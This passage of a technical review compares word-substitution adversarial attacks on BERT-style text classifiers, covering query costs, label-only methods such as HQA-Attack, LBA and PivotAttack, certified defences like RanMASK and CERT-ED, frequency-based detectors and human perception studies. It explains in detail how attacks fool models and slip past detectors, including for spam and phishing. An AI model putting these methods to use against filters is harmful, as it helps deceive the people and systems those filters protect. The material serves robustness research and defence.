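Yu and colleagues describe the candidates for their own attack, up to 30 neighbours per word, but not those for PWWS. PWWS made 4,681 queries, or about 18 per word, compared with about 7 per word in the study by Maheshwary and colleagues, so it probably had longer lists to test. The guided attack would still make far fewer queries than a version of PWWS with shorter lists, but the exact difference is uncertain even before counting the preparation. For BufferSearch, the comparison with TextFooler is more reliable than the one with PWWS, because Lv and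 colleagues built their synonym lists much as TextFooler does.

Of the attacks that use the same candidates as their competitors, Bayesian optimisation has the strongest results. On IMDB, it used 73% fewer queries than PWWS and 52% fewer than TextFooler, without succeeding less often or changing more words.

When all three methods use the same replacement words, Hybrid Select needs 1,136 fewer queries than PWWS but only 63 fewer than ordinary word-by-word ranking. It also changes 9% of the words, compared with 7% for word-by-word ranking and 5% for PWWS.

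## How many words must be changed, and who would notice?

The share of words an attack has to change depends on the length of the text, the permitted replacements and the search method. Yoo and colleagues isolated the effect of the search method by comparing methods only on texts where all of them had fooled the model. The table below gives their results for BERT on Yelp with replacements from counter-fitted vectors. The figures in the third column are for a review of average length, 157 words.

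| Search method | Changed words | Words in an average review | Queries | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, b = 8 | 3.2% | 5 | 5,546 | 20% |
| Greedy search | 3.4% | 5 | 810 | 22% |
| PWWS | 4.4% | 7 | 259 | 27% |
| Genetic algorithm | 5.1% | 8 | 5,098 | 34% |
| Importance ranking (UNK) | 6.5% | 10 | 187 | 44% |
| Particle swarm | 6.6% | 10 | 20,279 | 47% |
| Random word order | 8.2% | 13 | 61 | 59% |

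These shares describe the texts that were easier to attack. Random order fooled BERT on only 30% of the reviews, so at least 70% of them are missing from the comparison. The query counts are averages over each method's own successful attacks.

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a language model, in this case GPT-2. For a text with the words w_1 to w_L, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) · Σ log P(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1})), summed over i = 1, …, L

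An odd word has a low probability in its context, so it raises perplexity. In the table, perplexity rises with the share of changed words.

### Why beam search changes fewer words than particle swarm

Beam search changes one more word each round, so a text that succeeds in round five has five changed words, and the search has already failed to find a solution with four. Greedy search keeps only one text per round, so it sometimes needs an extra round.

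With importance ranking, weak early swaps stay in the text while the search moves on to better ones.

Particle swarm uses the most queries in the table, yet changes twice as many words as beam search. A particle can pick up several swaps at once, and the score measures only the model's confidence, so it doesn't penalize useless swaps. Once a particle fools the model, the search returns it with any useless swaps still in place. Fewer of these can accumulate in short texts. On MR with HowNet, particle swarm changes 6.5% of the words and beam search changes 6.1%.

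An attacker can also remove useless swaps afterwards, as the guided attack by Yu and colleagues does.

The table shows roughly how many extra queries an attack needs to leave one more word unchanged. PWWS changes about three fewer words than importance ranking but uses 72 more queries, or some 20 per word. Moving from PWWS to greedy search takes about 370 extra queries per word, and moving from greedy search to beam search takes about 14,000. An attacker who wants to change a smaller share of the words in long texts should therefore try PWWS or greedy search before a wide beam.

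### What a percentage means in words

Changing 5% of the words means changing one word in a 20-word review and about eleven in a 215-word review. An attack must change at least one word, so a 4% limit would rule out every attack on the 20-word review.

Longer texts need more word swaps, but a smaller share of their words changes. With HowNet, beam search changes 6.1% of the words in MR reviews and 2.4% in Yelp reviews. Yelp reviews are about eight times as long, so at average lengths this is a little over one word per MR review and a little under four per Yelp review.

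The source of the replacement words matters about as much as the search method. On Yelp, beam search changes 2.4% of the words with HowNet, 3.2% with counter-fitted vectors and 4.5% with WordNet. These three figures come from different sets of reviews, because each covers only the reviews on which every search method succeeded with that source.

### Guarantees that hold for any number of queries

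A defender can sometimes prove that changing up to a certain number of words in a text will not alter the model's answer. The proof covers every combination of changes within that limit, so it holds even if the attacker has unlimited queries. Researchers call this certified robustness.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, certify a classifier against synonym substitution by voting over randomly altered copies, but the defender has to know the attacker's synonyms in advance. BERT-Attack breaks that assumption because it generates its replacements as it goes along. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, avoid the problem by hiding words instead of replacing them. Their defence, RanMASK, works as follows:

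1. It makes many copies of the text and masks a random selection of words in each, for example 90% of them.
2. A model trained on masked texts classifies every copy.
3. The label with the most votes is the answer.

Suppose that the text has h words, that k of them stay visible in each copy, and that the attacker changes d words. The share of copies that hide all the changed words is

C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

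where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. These copies look the same whether or not anyone has altered the text, so the attacker has no influence on their votes. If they provide a majority for the correct label on their own, the answer can't change. Zeng and colleagues write this condition as

p − β · Δ > 0.5

Here p is the share of copies of the original text that the model classifies correctly, with an allowance for sampling error. Δ is the share of copies in which at least one of the attacked positions is visible, and β is the model's accuracy on those copies. The product β · Δ is the share of all copies that the model classifies correctly but the attacker might overturn.

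In a 40-word news article with 90% of its words masked, four words stay visible. If the attacker changes four words, 64% of the masked copies hide all of them. That share falls to 57% with five changed words, 51% with six and 45% with seven. So no model, however accurate, can have a guarantee against seven changes at this masking rate.

Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies for each prediction and 5,000 for each guarantee, which holds with 95% confidence. The last column below gives the median, so at least half of the test texts have a guarantee for that many words.

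| Masking rate, AG News | Accuracy | Published guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 word |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 words |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 words |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 words |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 words |

On SST-2, the published guarantee covers one changed word at a masking rate of 30%, with 92.4% accuracy, and two changed words at 70%, with 83.3% accuracy. At 90%, accuracy falls to 49.6%, no better than chance. The sentiment of a sentence often depends on one or two words, and at that rate most of the masked copies hide them.

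The published guarantees are probably one word too high. When the attacker changes a single word, the share of copies that hide it equals the masking rate, so a rate of 40% can't produce a safe majority. Yet the paper reports a guarantee of one word at that rate. The cause may be the pseudocode, which raises d, the number of changed words, until the condition fails and then returns that d instead of the last value that passed. If the experiments used the same rule, the paper's headline results of five words on AG News and two on SST-2 should be four and one.

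The estimate of β also has a weakness. Zeng and colleagues set β equal to p after finding that the two are nearly equal for randomly chosen positions, but attackers choose the words that matter most. The model is probably more accurate on copies that show those words, so an attacker can overturn more votes than the estimate allows.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, delete words instead of masking them. Their guarantee also covers inserted and deleted words, which a substitution guarantee doesn't. If the defender deletes each word with probability q, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the vote shares of the two leading labels (again with an allowance for sampling error), the number of edits covered is

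r = ⌊log_q((2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2)⌋

With q = 0.9, μ₁ = 0.95 and μ₂ = 0.05, the logarithm is 5.67, so the guarantee covers five edits. A unanimous vote would raise that to only six.

Huang and colleagues also retested RanMASK. LUN and SatNews are datasets for detecting unreliable news.

| Dataset | Average words | Masking: median guarantee | Deletion: median guarantee | Accuracy without defence → with deletion |
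|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 2 | 2 | 94.8% → 93.3% |
| IMDB | 231 | 2 | 2 | 93.5% → 88.3% |
| Spam emails | 228 | 6 | 6 | 98.0% → 97.8% |
| LUN | 270 | 6 | 6 | 99.2% → 98.3% |
| SatNews | 385 | 7 | 8 | 94.2% → 92.1% |

Masking protects against two changed words on AG News here, while Zeng and colleagues report three to five for masking rates of 80% to 95%. *RobustMask* (2025), a later variant for models that rank search results, also places no limit on which substitute words the attacker may use.

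Most attacks change far more words than these guarantees cover. In tests by Maheshwary and colleagues, PWWS and TextFooler changed shares of the text equivalent to about 12 and 21 words in a 231-word IMDB review. A guarantee for two words rules out the subtlest attacks on a typical review, but not attacks that change this many words.

Voting can still make an attack harder when the text has no guarantee. On AG News, RanMASK cut TextFooler's success rate against RoBERTa from 83.2% to 39.6%. Part of that drop comes from giving the attack only vote shares. When RanMASK averaged the model's raw scores over the copies instead, TextFooler succeeded on 52.1% of texts. A weak swap can lower the scores slightly without changing any votes, so a score-based attack given only vote shares may not detect it.

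### Can software spot an altered text?

A defender can also try to recognise altered texts and reject them. Some defences look for suspicious sequences of queries, but a detector that checks each text separately can work even on an attacker's final submission.

Synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this for attacks on RoBERTa. The words that the PWWS attack replaced in IMDB reviews typically occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, while their replacements occurred about 80 times.

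The detector that Mozes and colleagues built reverses the process. It takes every word below a certain frequency and replaces it with its most common synonym or near neighbour, if that is more frequent. It then classifies the new text X′ and raises an alarm if the model's confidence in its first answer y has fallen by more than a threshold γ:

F_y(X) − F_y(X′) > γ

In one example, PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a short description of a romantic comedy. RoBERTa's prediction went from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. The detector restored both original words, and the prediction returned to 99.9% positive.

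Mozes and colleagues set γ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. These are the test results for RoBERTa. The simple attack in the first column picks words at random and replaces each with its most damaging synonym.

| Attack | IMDB: detected | SST-2: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attack | 92.0% | 74.7% |
| Genetic algorithm | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| PWWS | 76.4% | 65.6% |
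| False alarms on unaltered texts | 9.3% | 11.4% |

On IMDB, attacks with a narrower gap in word frequency are detected less often. The gap is widest for the simple attack and narrowest for PWWS. On SST-2, the genetic algorithm is the hardest to detect, although its gap is wider than PWWS's.

These rates are less useful in practice because Mozes and colleagues tested equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. Suppose that a PWWS attack altered 100 of 10,000 reviews. At the IMDB rates, the detector would catch 76 of them and flag about 920 unaltered reviews, so one alarm in 13 would be correct. With a stricter threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. At false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, it caught 33.6% to 90.0% of altered IMDB reviews and 31.7% to 67.2% of altered SST-2 sentences, depending on the attack and the threshold.

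An attacker who knows about the detector could use only replacements that are as common as the original words. In preliminary experiments, this made the attacks much less successful because it left them with fewer words to choose from. The detector therefore has some value even if attackers adapt to it.

Perplexity is another possible signal, but a weak one for careful attacks. Beam search raised it by only 20% on Yelp. Ordinary reviews probably vary by more than that, and a detector doesn't have the original text for comparison. On MR with WordNet, where a single bad synonym makes up a larger part of the text, beam search roughly doubled perplexity and particle swarm nearly tripled it.

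A successful attack often depends on a few fragile words, which is why masking works as a defence. Two newer detectors also make use of this. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) describes a detector that masks the most important words one after another and measures how far the text's internal vector moves each time. A small neural network then classifies the pattern of movements as an attack or not.

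*RTD-Guard* (2026) disputes the use of importance rankings to detect changed words. Once an attack has flipped the label, the ranking shows which words support the wrong label, and that can mislead the detector. RTD-Guard instead looks for the changed words directly, using a model pre-trained to recognise substituted words. Neither approach relies on word frequency alone, so common replacements wouldn't be enough to evade them.

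### What human readers notice

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people original and altered reviews. The altered reviews were at most 50 words long and came from nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants judged whether each review was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it.

In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals. In the reviews they suspected, they identified 45.3% of the changed words. They identified 52.4% when they were told how many words had changed.

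The participants were hardly better than software at spotting altered text. On SST-2, the frequency detector caught 57% to 75% of altered sentences, with about half as many false alarms as the participants. The two studies used different attacks and texts, so the comparison is rough. The participants also knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, which probably made them more suspicious than ordinary readers.

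The 60% figure comes mostly from heavily altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose reviews from the whole range up to 40% changed words to study the effect of that share. Only 223 of the 1,656 ratings of altered reviews in this part of the survey, about 13%, were for reviews with roughly 10% or fewer of their words changed. Readers were more suspicious when more words were changed, so they would probably notice fewer of the attacks in the Yelp table, which changed 3% to 8% of the words. But the Yelp reviews are longer, and this study didn't test texts of that length.

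A change in meaning is a separate problem. This table shows how often participants suspected each attack's reviews and how often they still gave them the original label:

| Source | Suspected | Original label kept |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 55.4% |
| Particle swarm | 68.5% | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 74.8% |
| Faster genetic algorithm | 46.5% | 84.2% |
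| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% |
| Improved genetic algorithm | 59.1% | 87.5% |
| Unaltered reviews | 21.4% | 88.8% |

The reviews altered by BAE were among the least suspicious, but participants gave them the original label only slightly more often than chance. BAE uses a masked language model to pick words that fit the sentence, so it can reverse a sentence's meaning and still leave it fluent enough not to look altered. The two genetic algorithms had an advantage in the comparison because they could change at most 20% of the words.

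Across all nine attacks, participants kept the original label for 71.9% of altered reviews. They disagreed with the label for the other 28%, but also for 11% of unaltered reviews, so the difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the damage caused by the attacks.

The results on grammar are harder to trust. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that participants reported fewer errors in texts they considered altered, and fewer errors as more words changed. An automatic checker found more errors as more words changed. Participants had to say whether the text *respected* the rules of grammar, so the analysis may have counted "yes" as an error. That would also explain why BERT-Attack had the lowest error rate when participants saw its reviews alone and the highest when they saw them beside the originals.

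### Few changes can still reverse the meaning

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of changed words and whether readers kept the original label. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* offers similar evidence. In that study, crowdworkers and four automated attacks tried to fool RoBERTa on the same 170 IMDB reviews, and other people then rated the altered reviews.

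| Attacker | Success | Sentiment kept | Changed words | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 49% | 58% | 7.5% | 11 |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | 4.0% | 293 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 5.4% | 140,956 |
| Faster genetic algorithm | 38% | 86% | 6.9% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | 8.4% | 515 |

The last two columns cover only successful texts that kept their sentiment. TextFooler changed the most words and kept the sentiment most often, while BAE changed the fewest and kept it less often. The share of words changed is a better guide to how natural a text sounds than to whether it keeps its sentiment. Naturalness ratings fell as the share rose, with a correlation of −0.31, so the share accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ratings.

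The crowdworkers' low count of 11 queries excludes those used to highlight the most important words for them, about one query per word of the review. They also needed far more time than the automated attacks, taking 111 minutes on average to alter four reviews. Although they were told to preserve the meaning, they changed the sentiment more often than any of the automated attacks did.

One reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and particle swarm changed it to "deepest". Either swap turns the criticism into something like praise. Raters still considered both versions very negative, presumably because the rest of the review was just as critical.

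A single-sentence review may have no other criticism to keep its original sentiment clear. This may be why readers kept the original label for only 55% of BAE's reviews in the survey of short texts, compared with 82% here. A 5% limit does little to preserve the sentiment of a 20-word review, because the one word the attacker can change may be the only one that expresses an opinion.

### Does an attacker need to be subtle?

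In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations Be Imperceptible?* (2022), Yangyi Chen and co-authors object that real attackers want to get a message past a filter, and that nobody will compare it with an original. Huang and colleagues followed the paper's advice to test more realistic targets. They added spam and unreliable news to their experiments because few people have a reason to attack a classifier of film reviews or news topics.

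Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view for texts that people will read. A phishing email with strange wording may get past the filter but fail to fool its recipient. Fake news must stay false and believable, and an insult must stay insulting. They accept that attacks on fully automated systems need different criteria.

The disagreement is mostly about naturalness. Almost every attacker needs the message to keep its meaning, so an attack that changes the meaning fails even if the wording sounds natural. Whether clumsy wording matters depends on the reader. A spammer who sends a million emails can succeed even if most recipients become suspicious, while someone impersonating a company's finance director can't. Neither has any reason to care about the share of changed words itself.

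This weakens the case for a strict limit on changed words when the aim is to measure a real threat, and it also limits the protection that certified robustness can offer. Half of the spam emails in the tests by Huang and colleagues had a guarantee against six edits, but a spammer who doesn't mind awkward sentences can make more than six. Detectors work better against such an attacker because each additional rare or ill-fitting word gives them more evidence.

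Adversarial training and audits also need correct labels, and the human studies show that changing only a small share of the words doesn't ensure that the labels stay correct. In the survey of short reviews, a check by human readers would have cast doubt on nearly half of BAE's successes and about one in seven of TextFooler's.

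## What changes when the model returns only a label?

Importance ranking relies on small changes in the model's probabilities, which labels don't show. If deleting "contrived" lowers the probability that a review is negative from 90% to 60%, the label is still "negative". An attacker who deletes each of a review's 20 words in turn may therefore get the same label 20 times and have no basis for ranking the words.

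How much an attacker learns from a reply depends on how often the label flips. If a share q of the queries flips it, the average reply carries

H(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. That is 0.08 bits if one query in a hundred flips the label, and 1 bit if half of them do. Labels are therefore most informative near the decision boundary, the dividing line between texts that the model puts in different classes. Most unaltered reviews lie too far from it for a single swap to cross.

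Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TextHacker*, suspect that this is why an earlier method of learning word importance worked well with scores but poorly with labels. They also point out that when a text already fools the model, synonym swaps easily restore the correct label. These swaps change the label often enough to show which words matter. Most label-only attacks therefore first find any text that fools the model, however clumsy, and then work back towards the original.

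### Fooling the model first

An attack usually starts by replacing words with random synonyms until the model returns the wrong label. In *HQA-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that this crude start, used against a convolutional network, changed 39% of the words in MR reviews (about eight out of 20) and 31% in IMDB reviews (about 67 out of 215).

The attack then brings the text closer to the original by restoring original words or trying closer synonyms. It always keeps the best version that the model still misclassifies, so the attack remains successful. The methods differ in how they choose the next change.

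Maheshwary and colleagues (2020) use a genetic algorithm, which later papers call HLBB, HLGA or HLA. It selects the altered texts most similar to the original, and keeping a large population of them takes many queries.

TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both from 2022, represent words as vectors, so changing a word becomes a movement in a continuous space. They query the model with trial texts and use the returned labels to estimate a gradient, the direction in which each word should move. TextHoaxer looks for high similarity to the original text, small movements and few changed words. LeapAttack moves the text close to the decision boundary, estimates the gradient there and converts the result back into real words. Liu and colleagues argue that inaccurate estimates waste some of these queries.

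TextHacker keeps a table of weights instead. Suppose the altered review contains "engineered" and the attack puts "contrived" back. If the model still gives the wrong label, "contrived" gains a reward r and "engineered" loses 2r, so the total weight of that position falls. If the label returns to "negative", the signs reverse and the position gains weight. The attack is more likely to restore or replace words at positions with low weights, and it also combines pairs of altered texts.

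HQA-Attack concentrates on restoring original words. It first tries the restoration that would make the text most similar to the original. If the model is no longer fooled, it tries the next best. After each successful restoration, it ranks the remaining words again, which takes no queries because the ranking uses only similarity.

Suppose the attack starts with eight changed words and ends with two. If its first choice always works, it needs six queries to restore six words and two more to find that neither remaining word can be restored. If the word it can restore is always the last one it tries, it needs 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35 queries. Going from 67 changed words to seven in an IMDB review takes between 67 and 2,257 queries, so a budget of a few hundred can run out before the attack finishes restoring words.

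HQA-Attack then tries to improve the words that have to stay changed. It tests five random synonyms for a word, keeps the best one that still fools the model, and compares five neighbours of that synonym by similarity alone. It uses these to calculate a promising direction in the vector space and picks a replacement in that direction. This second step adds little on long reviews. On IMDB, restoring words and then making random replacements cut the share of changed words from 31.0% to 3.9%, while the full attack reached 3.3%. The difference was larger on AG News, where the shares were 11.3% and 8.8%.

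LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, is meant to avoid getting stuck with early decisions. It picks a random position among those that the start changed, inserts a random synonym there and calculates whether the new text x′ is worth a query. The calculation compares x′ with the current text x*:

α = min(1, π(x′) · g(x* | x′) / (π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)))

Here g depends on similarity to the original, and π is the product of two scores. The first is higher for positions where changes have often produced a wrong label. The second combines similarity, the share of changed words, grammar and fluency, and gives half of the weight to the share of changed words. LBA sends x′ to the victim model only if α exceeds a random number, so a rejected text uses no query. The random number lets LBA occasionally accept an unpromising text, which may lead to a better one later.

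In a test on MR, BERT gave a wrong label to 29% of the texts that LBA sent it, which works out to about 0.87 bits per reply by the formula above. Without the score for positions, only 22% received a wrong label, and the share of changed words rose from 14.0% to 16.6%. But LBA only changes words that the random start changed, so it can miss a solution that requires changing any other word.

### What extra queries buy

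Guo and colleagues tested five label-only attacks and TextFooler against BERT with the same budgets. These are their results for MR reviews, with the random start counted in the budget.

| Attack | Success: 50 queries | 100 | 150 | Changed words: 50 queries | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (score-based) | 13.7% | 51.9% | 73.2% | 11.4% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| Genetic algorithm | 90.7% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 31.0% | 27.2% | 24.1% |
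| TextHoaxer | 90.7% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 21.6% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| LeapAttack | 90.7% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 23.6% | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| HQA-Attack | 90.7% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 25.2% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| LBA | 90.7% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 14.0% | 12.4% | 12.1% |

Tripling the query budget raises TextFooler's success rate by 60 percentage points. The label-only attacks gain only four points, but they change fewer words. HQA-Attack, for example, changes about three words in a 20-word review instead of about five. Extra queries produce new successes in the score-based setting, but in the label-only setting they mostly improve attacks that had already succeeded.

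TextFooler changes a larger share of words as the budget grows because the average then includes harder reviews, which need more changes. The 11.4% average at 50 queries covers only the easiest seventh of the reviews, so it doesn't mean TextFooler is subtler than LBA. Guo and colleagues therefore leave TextFooler out of their comparison of text quality wherever its success rate is more than 20 points behind.

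At 150 queries, LBA beats TextFooler on both measures although it has less information. This is partly because TextFooler returns its first success without restoring any words. LBA's random start also filters synonyms only by part of speech, whereas TextFooler normally applies similarity thresholds as well. The comparison therefore doesn't show that labels are as useful as scores.

The pattern is similar on longer texts, though label-only success isn't always as flat. The table gives the results at the smallest and the largest budget:

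| Dataset | Queries | TextFooler: success | Label-only: success | HQA-Attack: changed words | LBA: changed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 → 150 | 13.7% → 73.2% | 90.7% → 94.6% | 25.2% → 14.4% | 14.0% → 12.1% |
| AG News | 100 → 300 | 16.1% → 55.9% | 78.0% → 87.7% | 33.7% → 14.9% | 14.3% → 12.7% |
| Yelp | 200 → 600 | 32.2% → 80.1% | 97.1% → 99.6% | 23.7% → 12.9% | 8.2% → 6.6% |
| IMDB | 400 → 1,000 | 40.3% → 75.0% | 87.3% → 93.3% | 17.9% → 10.1% | 4.2% → 3.7% |

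On AG News, label-only success rises by almost ten points, probably because the random start often needs more than 100 queries to find a wrong label. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the same kind of start with 1,000 queries reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 2.8%.

LBA's advantage is greatest when queries are scarce. On MR, the share of words it changes is 7.5 percentage points lower than the next best label-only attack's at 50 queries, but only 2.4 points lower at 150. Guo and colleagues report an average reduction of 56% at the smallest budgets, but their results for the four datasets give an average of about 50%.

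The other methods sometimes change almost the same share of words. Liu and colleagues attacked two commercial text-analysis services, from Google and Alibaba, using 100 MR reviews of at least 20 words and 350 queries per review. HQA-Attack changed 7.1% of the words on Google's service and TextHoaxer 7.2%, while both changed 6.2% on Alibaba's. HQA-Attack's texts were more similar to the originals, so it had chosen closer synonyms.

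### Do the repaired texts keep their meaning?

A success rate above 90% is less impressive if the altered reviews no longer deserve their original labels. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 reviews altered by each attack, with budgets of 100 queries for MR and 700 for IMDB. These are the shares that received the original label:

| Attack | MR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 62.8% | 64.4% |
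| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 88.3% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 67.5% | 86.9% |
| LBA | 70.4% | 90.6% |

On MR, LBA fools BERT on 93.6% of the reviews. Volunteers matched the original label on 70.4% of the altered reviews they read, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If that rate holds for all the reviews that fool BERT, only about 66% of reviews (0.936 × 0.704) both fool the model and keep their label for a reader. Readers also disagree with some labels of unaltered reviews, so the attack doesn't cause all of the disagreement.

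Much of the damage comes from the changed words. One positive MR review in the study calls a film the best espionage picture to come out in weeks. LBA fooled BERT by changing "best" to "preferable". TextHoaxer's version begins "sorta manages to eloped the cuffed of its singly".

Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the texts from the smallest budgets. It gave the original label to 91.5% of the unaltered MR reviews but 66.2% of those altered by LBA. It rated 38% of LBA's MR reviews and 16% of its AG News articles as fully understandable. LBA still did best of the five attacks on both measures on every dataset.

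A larger query budget may help preserve the label. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, whose main experiments allowed 1,000 queries, volunteers gave the original label to 87.4% of HQA-Attack's MR reviews, 22 percentage points more than in the test with 100 queries. On IMDB, where the LBA study's texts were made with 700 queries, the two results are almost the same, at 88.6% and 88.3%. Different volunteers and reviews could also account for some of the gap on MR.

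### Why five attacks share one success rate

The five label-only attacks have identical success rates because they use the same random start. If that start finds a text that fools the model, every attack succeeds, because the text still fools the model after the repairs. Otherwise every attack fails, because there is no text to repair. Liu and colleagues give the same reason for reporting a single accuracy figure for all the attacks in each of their tests. The success rate in such tests can't be used to compare how well the attacks repair texts.

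When the number of changed words is capped, restoring more of the original words can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Suppose that the random start changes eight words in a 20-word review, and that one attack restores all but two of them while another restores all but three. Both attacks succeed without a cap, but only the first succeeds under a cap of 10%, which allows two changed words.

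Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the share of changed words stays below a maximum. In their tests against BERT on AG News, TextHacker succeeded 63.2% of the time, the genetic algorithm 54.7% and TextHoaxer 52.0%. TextHacker also beat both on the other four classification datasets. The score-based particle swarm search did slightly better than TextHacker on MR, at 74.4% compared with 73.1%, but worse on the other four datasets.

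Two 2026 papers show how much the cap matters, because both tested the same three attacks against BERT on MR with 100 queries. Guo and colleagues state no cap. *PivotAttack* uses one that starts at 10%, although it doesn't explicitly say that the competing attacks had the same cap.

| Attack | LBA study: success | LBA study: changed words | PivotAttack study: success | PivotAttack study: changed words |
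|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 93.6% | 27.2% | 36.6% | 5.3% |
| TextHoaxer | 93.6% | 16.9% | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| LeapAttack | 93.6% | 17.0% | 37.6% | 5.0% |

The low shares in the last column suggest that the competitors did have a cap. In a review of 18 words, the average length in that study, 5% is about one word, so most of these successes probably needed only one swap.

### Starting from the original text

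When queries are strictly capped, changing eight words and then restoring most of them may waste queries. Some attacks therefore start from the original text and look for the few words that matter.

LimeAttack adapts LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's answers. LIME hides random groups of words, records the answers and fits a simple model that gives each word a weight. Hiding several words at once flips the label more often than deleting one, so labels alone can be enough to rank the words roughly. LimeAttack then uses beam search to choose the replacements.

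PivotAttack looks for words that hold the label in place. For a set of words S, it estimates

p_S = the share of altered versions that keep their label when the words in S stay and random other words are masked

In the review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserved the label more often than keeping any other single word, but still fell short of the 85% threshold. Keeping "great" and "character" together passed it, so these two words became the pivot set. The attack then replaces the words in this set. Because the attack tests words together, it can find combinations that a ranking of single words would miss.

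Estimating p_S takes many queries. PivotAttack uses more of them on the sets whose ranking is still uncertain. With a budget of 100, it reserves up to 80 queries for this step. In the first round, that allows fewer than five queries per word for an 18-word review and fewer than one per word for a 133-word Yelp review. One masked text can count as a sample for several sets, but the estimates for long texts are still very rough.

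The theory behind this procedure offers little protection against bad estimates. It guarantees that the chosen set's p_S is within ε of the best value with probability at least 1 − δ. *PivotAttack* sets ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.85, so p_S, which lies between 0 and 1, is guaranteed to be within 0.9 of the best value with a probability of only 15%.

These are the success rates against BERT with 100 queries. HyGloadAttack is a newer attack that combines a random start with gradient-like estimates.

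| Attack | Starts from | MR | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | Original text | 47.5% | 30.6% | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| LimeAttack | Original text | 40.1% | 27.2% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| HyGloadAttack | Random start | 41.3% | 25.0% | 16.3% | 9.7% |
| TextHacker | Random start | 38.5% | 19.2% | 14.8% | 7.4% |
| LeapAttack | Random start | 37.6% | 22.5% | 12.0% | 6.1% |

PivotAttack had a clear lead on the short texts. On the longer Amazon and Yelp reviews, HyGloadAttack did as well or slightly better, so starting from the original text isn't always an advantage. PivotAttack's lead was also smaller against most other models. On MR, it succeeded on 51.5% of reviews against a convolutional network, compared with 48.8% for LimeAttack, and on 39.4% against ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, compared with 38.6% for LimeAttack.

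Part of the lead may come from a looser cap. PivotAttack raises its limit on changed words while it has queries left:

h = min(h_max, 0.1 + remaining queries / length of the text)

With ten queries left for a 20-word review, the second term is 60%, so the limit is often h_max, whose value is missing from the paper's list of settings. When the limit was fixed at 10%, PivotAttack's success against an LSTM fell from 50.6% to 47.2% on MR and from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp. The best competitors reached 48.3% on MR and 14.5% on Yelp. If the competitors also had a fixed limit of 10%, PivotAttack had no advantage over them in these two tests when its limit was the same.

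Choosing the pivot words at random lowered success to 46.0% on MR and 13.7% on Yelp. The search for pivot words therefore helps, but the attack keeps most of its original success rate without it.

### Under a cap, extra queries buy successes again

Chen and colleagues tested several of the same attacks with 1,000 queries, a cap of 10% and a minimum similarity of 0.9. Their DistilBERT results can be compared with those from *PivotAttack* for 100 queries. VIWHard, the last attack in the table, uses a separately trained model to find important words without querying the victim.

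| Attack | Yelp: 100 queries | Yelp: 1,000 queries | SST-2: 100 queries | SST-2: 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 7.0% | 63.8% | 20.0% | 36.6% |
| LeapAttack | 7.6% | 52.0% | 25.9% | 18.7% |
| TextHacker | 8.0% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 15.1% |
| LimeAttack | 8.0% | 19.0% | 27.8% | 31.6% |
| VIWHard | 6.7% | 12.5% | 27.6% | 25.8% |

Extra queries can't cause the falls on SST-2, so the two sets of tests must differ in other ways. *PivotAttack* leaves out SST-2 sentences of ten tokens or fewer, which a 10% cap makes hard or impossible to attack. The minimum similarity of 0.9 is another likely reason.

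That stricter rule should also lower success on Yelp, yet TextHoaxer's success rises from 7% to 64%. This is probably because 100 queries are too few to bring a heavily altered long review under the cap, while 1,000 are often enough. LimeAttack, which starts from the original, gains much less. A random start may therefore suit long texts when many queries are allowed, although TextHacker's small gain shows that the quality of the repairs matters too.

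### Using several attacks in turn

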